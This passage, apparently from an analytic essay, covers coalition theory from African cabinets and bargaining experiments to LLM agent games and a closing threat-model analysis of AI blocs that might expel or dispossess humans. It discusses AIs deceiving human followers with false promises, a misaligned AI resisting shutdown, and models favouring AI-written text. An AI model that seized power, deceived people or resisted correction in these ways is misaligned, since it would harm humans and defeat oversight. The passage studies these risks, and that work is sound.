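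The model's good fit does not prove that leaders feared revolts. Another researcher had counted only five rebellions in these 15 countries between 1960 and 2004. The model predicts few rebellions if leaders usually prevented them, but with so few to study, the paper had to infer the cost of revolt largely from the cabinets it was trying to explain.

Their evidence from changes in foreign policy has the same weakness. The estimates imply that revolts would have been less destructive after the Cold War, and again after France reduced its military role in Africa in 1994. They argue that foreign weapons and troops had made civil war so destructive that leaders could safely exclude more people. In their calculations, a 5 percent increase in the value that survives a revolt raises the share of the population represented in cabinet from 76 to 89 percent and cuts the share of posts held by the leader's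 group from 24 to 14 percent. But many African countries introduced multiparty elections in the same years, which could also have led to broader cabinets.

A cabinet seat may do little for a group's ordinary members. Francois and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that even when each group's elite gets a proportional share, other people can still get an unfair one. In their model, the leader has to satisfy only those who can call their followers out to fight.

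### Why a leader might still want few supporters

Selectorate theory seems to predict small coalitions, the opposite of these broad cabinets. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some formal part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders want a small winning coalition because each member expects a reward. They also want a large selectorate, which makes disloyal supporters easier to replace.

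In a simplified version, a leader has a budget of 1,000 a year and a selectorate of 1,000 people. A rival offers the whole of the first year's budget to those who help him take power. After that he picks his permanent supporters at random from the selectorate, so today's supporters may find themselves left out. If people value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, the leader must spend the following amounts to keep everyone loyal:

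| Supporters the leader needs | Annual payment to each | Total paid | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.10 | 110 | 890 |
| 500 | 0.36 | 182 | 818 |
| 900 | 0.58 | 526 | 474 |

When the leader needs only 100 supporters, each knows the rival will probably drop them. A loyal supporter can expect payments worth 11 over time, while a defector gets 10 at once and can expect only about 1 more later. A small reward is therefore enough to prevent defection. If the leader needs 900, nearly everyone would also have a place under the rival, so the leader must pay much more for their loyalty. Fuller versions of the theory add public goods, such as roads and security, which become a cheaper way to win support as the coalition grows.

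The two theories conflict less than they seem to. Selectorate theory measures a coalition by the number of people a leader has to reward, while Francois and colleagues measure it by the population those people can influence. An African president might include ministers from groups that make up three-quarters of the population while depending on only a few hundred powerful people, which selectorate theory would still class as a small coalition. Both theories imply that leaders stop adding partners once the threat is under control.

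But selectorate theory takes the required number of supporters as given, usually based on a country's political institutions. The African study offers an explanation for that number, so it is more useful for predicting which weak partners will survive. If a group loses its ability to revolt, the leader can stay in power without it, whatever the formal rules are.

### Giving a rival a post or giving it power

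Including a dangerous group in a ruling coalition can make it easier for that group to stage a coup. In *The Enemy Within* (2011), Philip Roessler argued that African rulers often excluded ethnic rivals for this reason. Exclusion made a coup harder but civil war more likely. A ruler may accept that trade-off because a coup can end his rule overnight, while a rebellion in a distant province may never reach the capital.

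Roessler's argument implies that stronger groups do not always win inclusion. A ruler may give posts to a group strong enough to rebel, but may find a group with officers near the palace too dangerous to keep there. A weak group's main problem, by contrast, is that nobody has reason to fear it.

Anne Meng, Jack Paine and Robert Powell argue in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (2023) that sharing power means more than sharing money or jobs. The ruler must also give the partner a way to punish him if he takes the money or jobs back. A minister without soldiers, followers or control of an important institution may lose his post as soon as the ruler no longer needs him.

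Cabinet posts can even weaken future opposition. Leonardo Arriola, Jed DeVaro and Anne Meng reported in 2021 that African governments that had brought more opposition politicians into their cabinets tended to face more divided oppositions in later elections. A leader who expects this result might give a threatening rival a post to separate him from his allies, and the rival may become less of a threat once he accepts.

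### Who could rebel and who was there to be seen?

African leaders gave cabinet posts to the larger ethnic groups mainly because of the harm those groups could do if excluded. Their inclusion did not depend on a foreign audience valuing it. The smallest groups could do much less harm, and in the model they receive posts only when one of their own members leads the country. Real cabinets did not follow that rule perfectly, but larger groups were much more likely to be included.

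Syria and Egypt in 1991 are a mixed case. Neither was likely to fight the United States over Kuwait, so the threat of revolt does not explain their inclusion. But they could have done political damage by opposing the war, and their presence helped Saudi Arabia, whose territory the coalition needed, justify having American troops on its soil. A partner with little military weight can matter a great deal if a pivotal member wants it included.

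The countries without armies that joined the 2003 Iraq War coalition were useful to the United States almost entirely because of how their support looked to others. If they had stayed out, the only harm to the United States would have been a shorter list of members. Costa Rica asked to be removed from the list in 2004, after its constitutional court ruled that supporting the war was unlawful. The request had no effect on the war, which was then in its second year.

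Switzerland's referendum gives outsiders more lasting influence, because politicians have to worry about voters each time they pass a law. The audiences for the Iraq coalitions had no such vote on the war. Voters could punish their own leaders at the next election, and foreign governments could refuse troops or bases. But this pressure could help a weak partner only while the audience wanted that partner included and the leader needed the audience.

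## Laboratory games with people and with AI agents

In a laboratory, experimenters can repeat much the same negotiation, which historians can't do with a past one, and change how many votes each player has, what each player knows and how much money is at stake. They can then see whether a leader still takes in a partner who has fewer votes, or one whose treatment nobody would notice. They can even include a player with no say and see whether anyone shares with that person.

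### Dividing a sum by majority vote

Most of the experiments use a game that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A group has to divide a sum of money. One randomly chosen player proposes a division, and everyone votes on it. If a majority accepts, the players get their shares and the game ends. If not, a proposer is again chosen at random, and the sum may be worth less in the new round.

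Suppose five players divide 100 points, and a rejection reduces the sum to 80. All five have the same prospects in the next round, so each can expect an average of 16 points from a rejection. A player who cares only about points will therefore accept any offer of 16 or more. The proposer needs two votes besides their own, so they offer two players 16 points each, keep 68 and give the other two nothing. In general, with n players and a discount factor of δ, the proposer offers a share of δ/n to each of (n − 1)/2 partners and keeps the rest.

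This prediction of a bare majority assumes that players ignore earlier rounds. If players can respond to them and are patient enough, almost any division can be an equilibrium, including an equal split among all five. Players might accept equal shares because they expect the group to punish a proposer who leaves someone out.

Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, collected the data from experiments on this game published up to 2018 and analysed the experiments in which all players had the same real bargaining power. The next table gives the share that proposers claimed for themselves in first-round proposals, after five games of practice.

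| Players | Discount factor | Messages allowed | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | No | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | No | 67% | 52% |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 67% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.8 | No | 68% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.8 | Yes | 68% | 56% |
| 7 | 0.5 | No | 79% | 26% |

Proposers asked for more than an equal share but much less than the theory predicts. In three-player groups, they asked for about half the money whether or not delay cost them anything. That is what each of two partners would get if they split everything equally and left the third player out. The seven-player figure, which comes from a single study with 28 participants, is also close to an equal split within a bare majority of four. Many people seem to split the money equally with their partners and give outsiders nothing.

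### How often people paid more than a majority

Baranski and Morton found that 62 percent of proposals, and 60 percent of those that passed, paid exactly the number of players needed for a majority. At most 38 percent of all proposals paid everyone, and fewer did if some proposals in the larger groups paid more than a majority but not everyone. Riker's size principle fits these results better than it fits the data on cabinets, but people often depart from it even when the prize is fixed and the quota is known.

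These figures count players as paid only if they were offered at least 5 percent of the money. The rule matters because a share can be merely a token amount. In one three-player experiment, 42 percent of the proposals that gave everyone something offered two players 22 units each and the third player 1. Two players could not split 45 evenly in whole units, so proposers may have given the third player the leftover unit for convenience.

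As players gained experience, their proposals became more likely to pay only a bare majority. The chance rose with each additional game by about 4 percentage points in three-player groups and 3 points in five-player groups. Letting players send messages before the proposal had a much larger effect, raising the chance by 33 points in groups of three and 18 points in groups of five.

Under majority rule, people are less kind to a player they can ignore when they are able to talk to each other. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (Agranov, 2020) explains why. Most of the messages are private, and players use them to tell the proposer how little they would accept, as if bidding in an auction for places in the coalition. In the earlier example, a player who expects to be left out has reason to offer a vote for 10 points instead of 16, and the others then have to match that offer. Some players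 also asked the proposer to exclude someone else.

Players use the same opportunity to talk very differently when the group needs a unanimous vote. Most messages are public, many are about fairness and equality, and the resulting divisions are more equal than without messages. Every player can block the deal, so a player who appeals to fairness can also refuse the offer. Under majority rule, an excluded player can make the same appeal, but the proposer can get the vote from someone else.

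Groups that act as a single player are also less generous than individuals. In an experiment by Anthony Bradfield and John Kagel that Baranski and Morton describe, teams proposed bare majorities more often than individuals did and kept more of the money. This matters for parties and governments, which usually make such decisions collectively, though a small team of students is a poor model of a cabinet.

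#### When more people got a share

The rules for changing a proposal affect how many players receive a share. In the basic game, the group votes on a proposal as it stands. Under an open amendment rule, a randomly chosen member may first suggest a different division. Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer tested both rules in groups of five. For the amounts they used, the theory predicted bare majorities under both rules, but larger coalitions were common under the open rule. Proposers may have feared that an excluded player would get the chance to amend. This resembles the insurance motive, because giving one more player a share makes that player less likely to oppose the deal.

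The source of the money matters too. In most experiments the experimenters supply it, so nobody has a special claim to it. Merkel and Vanberg had participants earn the money by answering quiz questions, and few tried to form a bare majority. Under both majority and unanimity rule, most proposals fell between an equal split and a split in proportion to the points each person had earned. A majority could still have taken everything, but people seemed unwilling to take what someone else had produced. This protection did not require the contributor to have a pivotal vote, but it does depend on the others recognising the contribution.

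In *Universalism in Experimental Committees* (1982), Gary Miller and Joe Oppenheimer found that committees tended to form bare majorities when no option was good for everyone. When an option gave all members at least as much as they could expect from competing, committees tended to choose it. This fits Weingast's explanation of universalism, which applies less well to Baron and Ferejohn's game because the prize there is fixed.

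Agranov also reports a test of Volden and Wiseman's model, in which the group can spend money on a common good as well as on individual payments. Behaviour followed the theory closely when players valued individual payments very little or very highly, but not in between. Overall, the groups provided more of the common good than the theory predicts.

Low bargaining power can even help a player who has a vote. Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg varied what each player would receive if talks broke down. Under majority rule, proposers more often invited players who would receive little in that case, because those players would accept less in return for their votes.

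### Caution, fairness and error

Proposers could be paying everyone simply as a precaution against rejection. Rejection can hurt a proposer, because players remember who excluded them. In five-player groups, players who had voted against a failed proposal offered its proposer an average of 11 percent of the money in the next round, compared with 17 percent for other players. Baranski and Morton estimate that a proposer whose plan failed could expect 17 percent of the money in a five-player group and 28 percent in a three-player group.

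These risks are too small to make equal sharing the best choice for a selfish proposer, unless the proposer is very pessimistic or strongly dislikes risk. In the three-player games without messages and with no cost of delay, proposers asked for an average of 52 percent of the money. A proposer who expected 28 percent after a rejection would do better on average by asking for 52 percent than by taking a certain third, as long as the chance of acceptance was above about 22 percent. A proposer who expected nothing after a rejection would need a 64 percent chance. Across the experiments, groups accepted 85 percent of proposals in the first round.

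So some proposers probably care about fairness, but fairness does not always require them to include everyone. In a model by economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people dislike having more than others as well as having less. A person's satisfaction is their own payoff minus β times the average amount by which they are ahead of each other player, where β measures how strongly they dislike being ahead.

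Suppose three of five players share 100 points equally and leave the other two with nothing. Each winner gets 33.3 points, which is 33.3 more than each excluded player gets and an average of 16.7 more than the other four players get. This split is worth 33.3 − 16.7β to a winner, and an equal split among all five is worth 20. A winner therefore prefers to include everyone only if β is above 0.8.

That is a demanding condition. In a game with one other person, someone with β above 0.5 would divide the money evenly even if the other person had no say. In a group of five, the same person might exclude two people if β was below 0.8, because having two equally well-off partners reduces the average gap. Someone who is generous in a two-player game may therefore be much less generous to an outsider when they can join a coalition of equals.

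Ilja van Beest, Henk Wilke and Eric van Dijk studied reluctance to exclude people more directly in *The Excluded Player in Coalition Formation* (2003). They found that concern for the excluded player could make people favour a larger coalition, especially when exclusion would harm that player. The effect depends on who is choosing, because people who care mainly about their own payoff have less reason to give up money for someone else.

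#### What practice can and can't tell us

Mistakes may also produce oversized coalitions. If players do not understand how little they need to offer for another vote, an equal split is an easy rule to follow. Baranski and Morton discuss a model by Salvatore Nunnari and Jan Zapal in which players make mistakes and misjudge their chance of proposing next. With both errors, proposers in the model sometimes pay more partners than they need, although no player cares about fairness.

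Bare majorities become more common with practice, which fits this explanation. But practice also teaches players how others behave. Someone who starts by sharing with everyone may become less generous after being excluded a few times, without having misunderstood the game. So if nothing else slowed the move towards bare majorities, error explains at most the part of the early sharing that disappeared with practice.

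Confusion and fairness can also reinforce each other. As one experiment made players' bargaining strength harder to work out, proposers moved towards equal shares, largely because the other players put more weight on fairness. This effect was weaker, but still present, among people with better analytical skills. A person who cannot tell what a strong bargainer would get may have little to go on except what seems fair.

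People can misjudge power even in simple games. Baranski and Morton studied three-player games in which players had different numbers of votes but any two could form a majority, so the votes made no difference to real bargaining power. Yet players with less than a third of the votes proposed bare majorities 71 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for those with more. Perhaps those with fewer votes felt more exposed to exclusion, or thought they were entitled to less.

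### A player with no say

In Baron and Ferejohn's game, every player has a vote, so the proposer might need any of them. *Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme 1993; journal article 1998) describes a three-person experiment with a powerless player who more closely resembles a partner nobody needs. A proposer divides 120 points among the proposer, a responder and this third player. The responder can accept the division or reject it, in which case all three get nothing. The third player cannot accept or reject it.

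The rules required the proposer to give each player at least 5 points. If all the players were purely selfish, the proposer should therefore get 110 points and the others 5 each, since the responder would rather have 5 points than none.

The researchers recruited 216 students at Tilburg University and varied what the responder learned before deciding. Some responders saw the full division, some saw only their own share, and some saw only the powerless player's share. The table shows the results for players who already had some experience of the game.

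| What the responder saw | Average offer to the responder | Average offer to the powerless player |
|---|---|---|
| The full division | About 40 points | About 10 points |
| Only the responder's share | About 40 points | Close to the minimum of 5 |
| Only the powerless player's share | Less than the powerless player received | At least about 10 points |

When the responder could see the full division, the powerless player received about 8 percent of the total, or 10 points, while the responder received a third. Only about 5 of those 10 points were a voluntary gift, because the rules required the rest. When the responder could not see the powerless player's share, the gift almost disappeared.

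Proposers treated responders in much the same way. They offered about a third of the money when responders could see their own share, and much less when responders could see only what the powerless player would get. Most of their generosity seems to have come from fear of rejection, since proposers who wanted responders to have a fair amount for its own sake should have offered about the same in both cases.

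The powerless player's share is harder to explain. Responders could have punished a proposer for treating that player badly, but experienced responders never rejected a division purely for that reason. Proposers seem to have overestimated how much responders cared about the powerless player. That player benefited either from this mistake or from proposers' wish to look decent to the responder.

#### Trying to look fair

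When responders saw only the powerless player's share, proposers could use it to mislead them. Proposers gave the powerless player a decent amount and kept most of the rest, hoping responders would assume that their own hidden share was decent too.

Responders were often suspicious. Among participants who played under all three information conditions, responders rejected 18 of 108 divisions when they saw only the powerless player's share, compared with 3 of 108 when they saw only their own and 1 of 108 when they saw everything. They rejected some divisions that gave the powerless player a low share, which could mean that the proposer was greedy, and some that gave a high share, which could look like an attempt to hide greed. Visible kindness to a powerless partner is therefore weak evidence of how a leader treats anyone else.

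In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang separated a preference for fairness from a wish to seem fair. Players chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for another person, or $5 each. About three-quarters chose $5 each. In another version, players knew what they would get from each option but had to press a button to learn what the other person would get. Pressing it was free, yet many did not. When the payments were in fact the same as before, fewer than half chose the equal option. Many people who share when they know how their choice affects the other person seem content not to find out.

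But people do not always share with the powerless just for show. In the dictator games that Christoph Engel surveyed in 2011, where one person divides money and the other has no say, people gave away about 28 percent on average, much more than the powerless player received in Güth and van Damme's experiment. The proposer in a dictator game does not need to buy anyone's consent, whereas a coalition leader must first satisfy the partners whose agreement is necessary.

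The three motives protect a surplus partner in different ways. A sincere concern for fairness works even when nobody is watching, but the experiments suggest that it secures a small share for the partner and varies greatly between people. A wish to look fair can protect the partner only while someone whose opinion matters can see how it is treated. Error is the least dependable protection, because leaders may learn that they do not need the partner.

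### Buying votes in the laboratory

Laboratory coalitions can exceed the quota for strategic reasons as well as out of generosity. Sebastian Fehrler and Maik Schneider tested Groseclose and Snyder's vote-buying model in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (2021). Two competing lobbies could pay committee members, and in the standard version one lobby made its offers first. As predicted, that lobby often bought more votes than it needed to win, so that its majority would be too expensive for the second lobby to break.

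Most of the predictions about how the lobbies' budgets and the members' preferences would affect the payments also held up. The model was less accurate when both lobbies had to make their offers at the same time. The result strengthens the case for the sequential model. It also shows that people can understand a fairly subtle reason for building an oversized coalition. The extra recipients all had votes that a rival could buy, so not every extra payment in a laboratory is a mistake or a gift.

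### Coalitions of language models

Some researchers now run coalition games with AI agents, which are language models that receive instructions and make choices in place of human players. For *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes with GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3. All three model families first appeared in 2023 or 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how today's strongest models would behave.

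The agents had to sort themselves into teams. Each agent belonged to exactly one team, which could be a team of one. Agents had scores for skills such as mathematics, factual knowledge and logic, and a team's score on each skill was that of its best member. Larger teams lost more value to coordination, and agents judged a team by its value per member.

The researchers measured how often the result was Nash-stable, meaning that no agent would prefer to join another team or work alone. They compared three ways of instructing the models:

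| Instructions to the agents | Stable results |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 41.8% |
| Reason step by step | 58.4% |
| Follow five steps for comparing coalitions | 73.2% |

A simple rule that matched agents greedily, without planning ahead, reached 52.1 percent. The five-step instructions clearly helped, but stability in this game does not mean agents kept partners they did not need. The game has no quota and no losing side, and a stable result could leave an agent alone.

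The paper's formulas make teamwork unattractive to the strongest agents. In its worked example, the first of three agents gets 0.10 in a pair with the second and 0.02 in a team of all three. By the same formula, it would get 0.31 alone. The agent with the highest average score across the skills will always do better alone than with an equal share of a team's value, because a team's average cannot exceed the sum of its members' averages and coordination costs rise faster than the number of members. An agent that excluded weaker partners here would be following the payoffs it was given, so its choice would not be evidence of any particular attitude towards them.

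The stability rates probably depend more on how consistently the models choose than on how much they value their partners. Guo and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 reliably picks the better of two coalitions only when their values differ by more than about 0.15, while the smallest differences in the game are around 0.08. When the values are closer, a model may choose a different team each time it is asked. If a stable result depends on ten close choices, and an agent makes each one consistently 97 percent of the time, all ten will be consistent about 74 percent of the time. At 92 percent consistency, this falls to 43 percent. Small improvements in consistency can therefore make coalitions much more stable without changing how much the agents value their partners.

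#### Do models share when they don't have to?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado studied generosity using six games, including a dictator game. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models generally cooperated less.

The contrast was especially large in a game where players could keep their points or put them into a common fund that benefited the whole group. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while the company's reasoning model o1 contributed 20 percent. This resembles how people move towards bare majorities as they gain experience, although the two models could differ for other reasons, such as how OpenAI trained them.

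We can't infer from either result what a model would do with real power. Language models learn from human writing, including articles and textbooks about these same games, so a model that gives half the points to a powerless player may be reproducing the answer it has most often seen people give. The points are also worth nothing to the model outside the game, so it gives up nothing of value by sharing them. And since no rival is competing for control, the model does not have to choose between sharing with a weak partner and keeping enough strength to survive.

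A better test would have a model choose between human and AI partners with identical votes, resources and records of keeping promises. Experimenters would then remove the human's vote and check whether the model still shared the prize with the human. Varying whether other agents could see the decision would help separate concern for the human from a wish to look fair, as Güth and van Damme's experiment did for people. We would still learn little about high-stakes choices unless the prize was useful for a goal the model was already pursuing.

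#### A preference for AI-written text

Language models seem to favour material written by AI. In *AI–AI Bias* (2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between two consumer products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than a small group of human raters did.

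If the AI-written descriptions were simply better, human raters should have preferred them about as strongly as the models did. Their weaker preference suggests that the models were responding to something other than quality as people judge it. But a model can favour a familiar style of writing regardless of who wrote it. The models were also choosing products and papers, not deciding whether to give the writer a share of anything.

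Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang tested the same bias in simulated hiring decisions in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The applicants who benefited were human, so this is not evidence that the models favoured AI systems over people.

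The models also tended to prefer résumés they had written to those written by other models. Unlike a shared preference for AI over humans, a preference for their own style would explain this. Simple countermeasures cut the bias by more than half, which also suggests that it is a habit in how the models judge text rather than a settled loyalty to other AI systems.

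## Whether balanced AI blocs would keep humans in

Suppose several AI blocs have roughly equal strength, none can rule alone, and all humans together are much weaker than any one bloc. A party's weight now includes anything that would count in a struggle, such as computing power, factories, weapons, money and legal authority. The blocs could divide everything among themselves, and it is disputed whether they would give humans a place anyway.

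That place could be a seat in the ruling coalition, with a say over what it does. It could also mean only that the coalition leaves humans alone, with their lives and property intact. Both would require the blocs to give up something they could take, but the second would require them to give up less. Most writers in this debate argue about the second.

Some writers doubt that AIs would form separate blocs or stay in them. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that one AI might gain an early lead and dominate the rest, or that several AIs might merge or build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals. In a 2022 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that rival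 factions might never form, because the AIs are copies of one model or were trained in similar ways. In any of these cases, there would be only one party, and it would not need partners.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, expects many kinds of AI to gain power gradually. In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), he puts the chance of an explosive feedback loop in AI software at 5 to 10 percent, though he calls the data on this extremely noisy. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that a single AI is certain to win. Balanced blocs are possible, but nobody has good grounds for counting on them.

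### What a small weight is worth

Uncertainty about who would win can make a weak partner valuable, but only in a close contest. Suppose two blocs with weights of about 5 expect an even fight, and their estimates of the difference between them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Adding humans with a weight of 0.2 raises a bloc's chance of winning from 50 to 66 percent. If the standard deviation is 2, adding them raises it only to 54 percent, because luck and error affect the outcome much more than they do. If one bloc is clearly ahead by 1, the humans hardly matter.

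Humans might have one advantage as partners because they would not share a hidden flaw that could make AIs built from the same model fail or desert together. A partner that acts independently is worth more than its size suggests, but humans would be independent only if they kept making their own decisions. Kokotajlo expects each AI faction to win human followers with highly persuasive false promises and dispose of them after the conflict. Followers who believed whatever one AI told them would add little independent judgement.

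Humans would be useful as insurance only if they had enough weight to replace a bloc that left the coalition. Suppose three AI blocs have weights of 5, 4.9 and 4.8, and humans have 0.2. A coalition needs more than half of the total of 14.9. If the two strongest blocs form a coalition and one leaves, the other needs a partner with a weight of about 2.5 to regain a majority. The third AI bloc has nearly twice that weight, while humans have less than a tenth of it.

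With many small blocs, the arithmetic can occasionally favour humans. If 20 blocs each have a weight of 1 and humans again have 0.2, ten blocs fall just short of a majority, but ten blocs plus humans have one. Humans could then replace an eleventh bloc that deserted. This protection is weak because adding a single bloc would remove it. With 21 blocs, ten plus humans would lose and eleven would win without humans, so humans could not replace a deserting bloc.

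Vote buying works only if humans control something that a rival could use. They might own the land under data centres, hold shares in AI companies, or vote in legislatures that the blocs still obey. A bloc might then pay humans to keep these from a rival. This could work well while AIs operate under human institutions, but it would stop once a bloc could ignore a court order or easily seize the land. A bloc that could win human votes by persuasion would also have less reason to pay for them.

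#### The power to do damage

Humans might protect themselves by being able to do serious damage to AIs that expelled them. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast AXRP, Assadi pointed out that weak groups often do a lot of damage in insurgencies even when they lose. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' property became, the more humans could destroy, unless the AIs also became much better at security.

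Suppose humans own 2 percent of the world's wealth and AIs own the rest, and a war between them would have a 30 percent chance of destroying a tenth of what the AIs own. By attacking, the AIs would expect to lose 2.9 percent of world wealth, more than the 2 percent they would gain. If better security cuts the chance of that damage to 10 percent, their expected loss falls to about 1 percent, and they would come out ahead by attacking.

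As long as humans owned anything worth taking, they would therefore need a way to do damage that the AIs could not disable first. Having such a weapon could also make them a target. The threat would protect humans only if they held back when the AIs left them alone, and Assadi said he would not be at all optimistic about humans who waged a terrorist campaign against AIs.

#### Something to sell

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that trade could help keep peace between humans and AIs. Under current law, they argue, humans and AIs with conflicting goals are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. The owners of a misaligned AI want to switch it off or reprogram it, so it has reason to resist, and each side does best by striking first and decisively. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages, the two sides could make many small exchanges. The profits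 from continued trade could then be worth more than a victory that ended it.

They argue that human work may keep its value for longer than many people expect, even if AIs become better at everything. The reason is comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 1,000 units of research or make ten repairs, while a human can make only one repair. The AI gives up 100 units of research for each repair it makes, so it gains by paying a human anything worth less than that to make the repair instead.

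Comparative advantage makes trading with humans better for the AIs than not trading, but seizing the humans' resources may be better still. If the land and electricity that support the human for that hour could run an AI that produced 150 units of research, the AIs would gain more by taking those resources than the repair saves. Trade therefore protects humans only while their work is worth more to the AIs than the resources they use, or while the AIs would lose enough in a war to make up the difference. Even then, the AIs could trade with humans without including them in the ruling coalition. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that these rights are not a panacea.

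### Blocs of 5 and 4.9

In the model of self-enforcing coalitions, a weak player can survive because two stronger ones do not trust each other. In the author's own example calculation, which is not a forecast, one AI bloc has a weight of 5, another has 4.9 and humans have 0.2, for a total of 10.1.

| Ruling group | Strongest member's share of the group's power | Next step if more than half can expel | Next step if more than 60% is needed |
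|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs and humans | 49.5% | Nobody leaves | The two blocs expel the humans |
| Both blocs | 50.5% | The stronger bloc expels the weaker | Nobody leaves |
| Stronger bloc and humans | 96% | The bloc expels the humans | The bloc expels the humans |
| Weaker bloc and humans | 96% | The bloc expels the humans | The bloc expels the humans |

If more than half of all power is enough to expel someone, the two blocs could easily remove the humans. But the stronger bloc would then have 50.5 percent of the remaining power and could remove the weaker one, so the weaker bloc refuses to help. For the same reason, humans refuse to join either bloc against the other, so all three stay.

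If an expulsion takes more than 60 percent, neither bloc can remove the other once they are alone together. The blocs then no longer need humans between them, and with 98 percent of all power they can expel the humans. Humans lose their protection once the threshold reaches about 50.5 percent and don't regain it until about 98 percent. Humans are therefore protected in this example only if a bloc would act on an advantage of 5 to 4.9, which nobody could measure reliably.

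Humans also need at least as much weight as the gap between the blocs, which is 0.1. If humans have only 0.05, the stronger bloc has slightly more than half of the total weight and expels both of the others. So the weaker bloc has a reason to keep human weight from falling below 0.1. But it could also add 0.1 to its own weight. The two blocs would then be equal and safe from each other, and they could drop the humans.

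Growth can remove the protection even if humans lose nothing. Suppose both blocs double in strength every year while humans stay at 0.2. After one year the blocs have 10 and 9.8, and the gap between them has grown to 0.2, so humans are only just strong enough to close it. If the growth continues, the gap soon exceeds their strength. To stay safe, humans would have to grow as fast as the gap does.

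#### Who would be next after one AI?

Kokotajlo grants that humans and all the AIs but one might form a coalition against the remaining AI, then asks whom the coalition would turn on next. He answers that humans eventually become more of a liability than an asset to their side, because AIs gain power much faster.

If the example includes a third AI bloc with a weight of 4.8, then in the model, under majority rule, the two weaker blocs join with the humans and expel the strongest bloc. They prefer the humans as a partner because the humans, with a weight of 0.2, take a much smaller share. The expulsions then stop because the remaining blocs, with weights of 4.9 and 4.8, still need the humans between them.

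If humans have only 0.05, they cannot make up the difference in power between any two blocs. The three blocs are safe together without humans and expel them first. If an expulsion takes more than 60 percent, the two weaker blocs can expel both the strongest bloc and the humans, even when humans have 0.2. Kokotajlo's pessimism is therefore right if human power falls too far behind or if blocs are unwilling to fight over small advantages. Each of these conditions seems more likely than the narrow balance that would keep humans in.

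### Partners kept for their values or their standing

Shared values could help humans even if they have little power, but that depends on where their values lie relative to the blocs'. If policy is an average weighted by power, humans with a weight of 0.2 can barely move it. For example, if the bloc of 5 is at position 2 on a ten-point scale and the bloc of 4.9 is at position 8, adding humans who fully agree with the stronger bloc shifts policy by less than a tenth of a point. Humans would do better as go-betweens, if the blocs disagreed with each other and humans stood in the middle.

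Kokotajlo expects the opposite arrangement, in which AIs differ among themselves but all want something systematically different from what humans want. Assadi finds that most leading models have values much closer to his own than the average person's are. This is his impression of how they talk, and it is weak evidence of what they would do with power. The similarity might not last either. Assadi told Filan that the first powerful AIs will probably be easy to align, but that their successors' values will drift as some kinds of AI are copied more than others.

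Blocs would include humans for legitimacy only if some audience wanted humans included and had something the blocs needed. Humans could be that audience only while they controlled something valuable. A better candidate is an AI bloc whose developers had trained it to care about human consent. If the coalition could not win without that bloc, the others might accept humans to keep it. Humans' place would then depend on the coalition still needing that bloc and the bloc still caring about human consent.

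AIs that sincerely care about humans could treat them fairly even if nobody were watching and humans had no power. People already protect some animals this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that the limits of that protection follow human values and tastes. Pets have some legal protection, but most other animals have very little. Filan and Assadi discussed dogs as a hopeful case, and Assadi said that Anthropic's Claude already seems to love humans in a similar way. Filan replied that this told them little about other companies' models. Experiments with language models cannot settle the question, because they involve points in a game rather than real power. In laboratory experiments, even people who shared with a powerless player usually gave that player only a small part.

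### Would every AI fear its turn?

In his main argument, Assadi proposes that AIs should have property rights, because AIs with something to lose would want to preserve the system that protects it. If they seized everything humans owned, each AI would have to wonder whether it might be next. Even an AI that nobody threatened would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. This argument does not depend on human strength, shared values or trade.

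His example is Alaska, where individuals, companies and the state own property worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would feel that their property was safe afterwards. He also cites Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, although civil war was also devastating the country.

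Alaska is an imperfect comparison. Filan pointed out that Alaskans could fight back, and that an American from another state can easily imagine being in their position. Alaskans also produce useful things. If humans produced nothing, AIs could adopt a rule that excludes only those who are no longer productive, and a productive AI would have no reason to feel threatened by it.

Assadi answered with three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability. Type A does useful work today, but better AIs will probably make it obsolete. It would then be in the same position as humans, with savings and nothing to sell. If it had helped to establish that the strong may rob the useless, stronger AIs could rob it under the same rule. On this view, every AI that expects to be overtaken has a reason to defend human property.

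#### How much fear would be enough?

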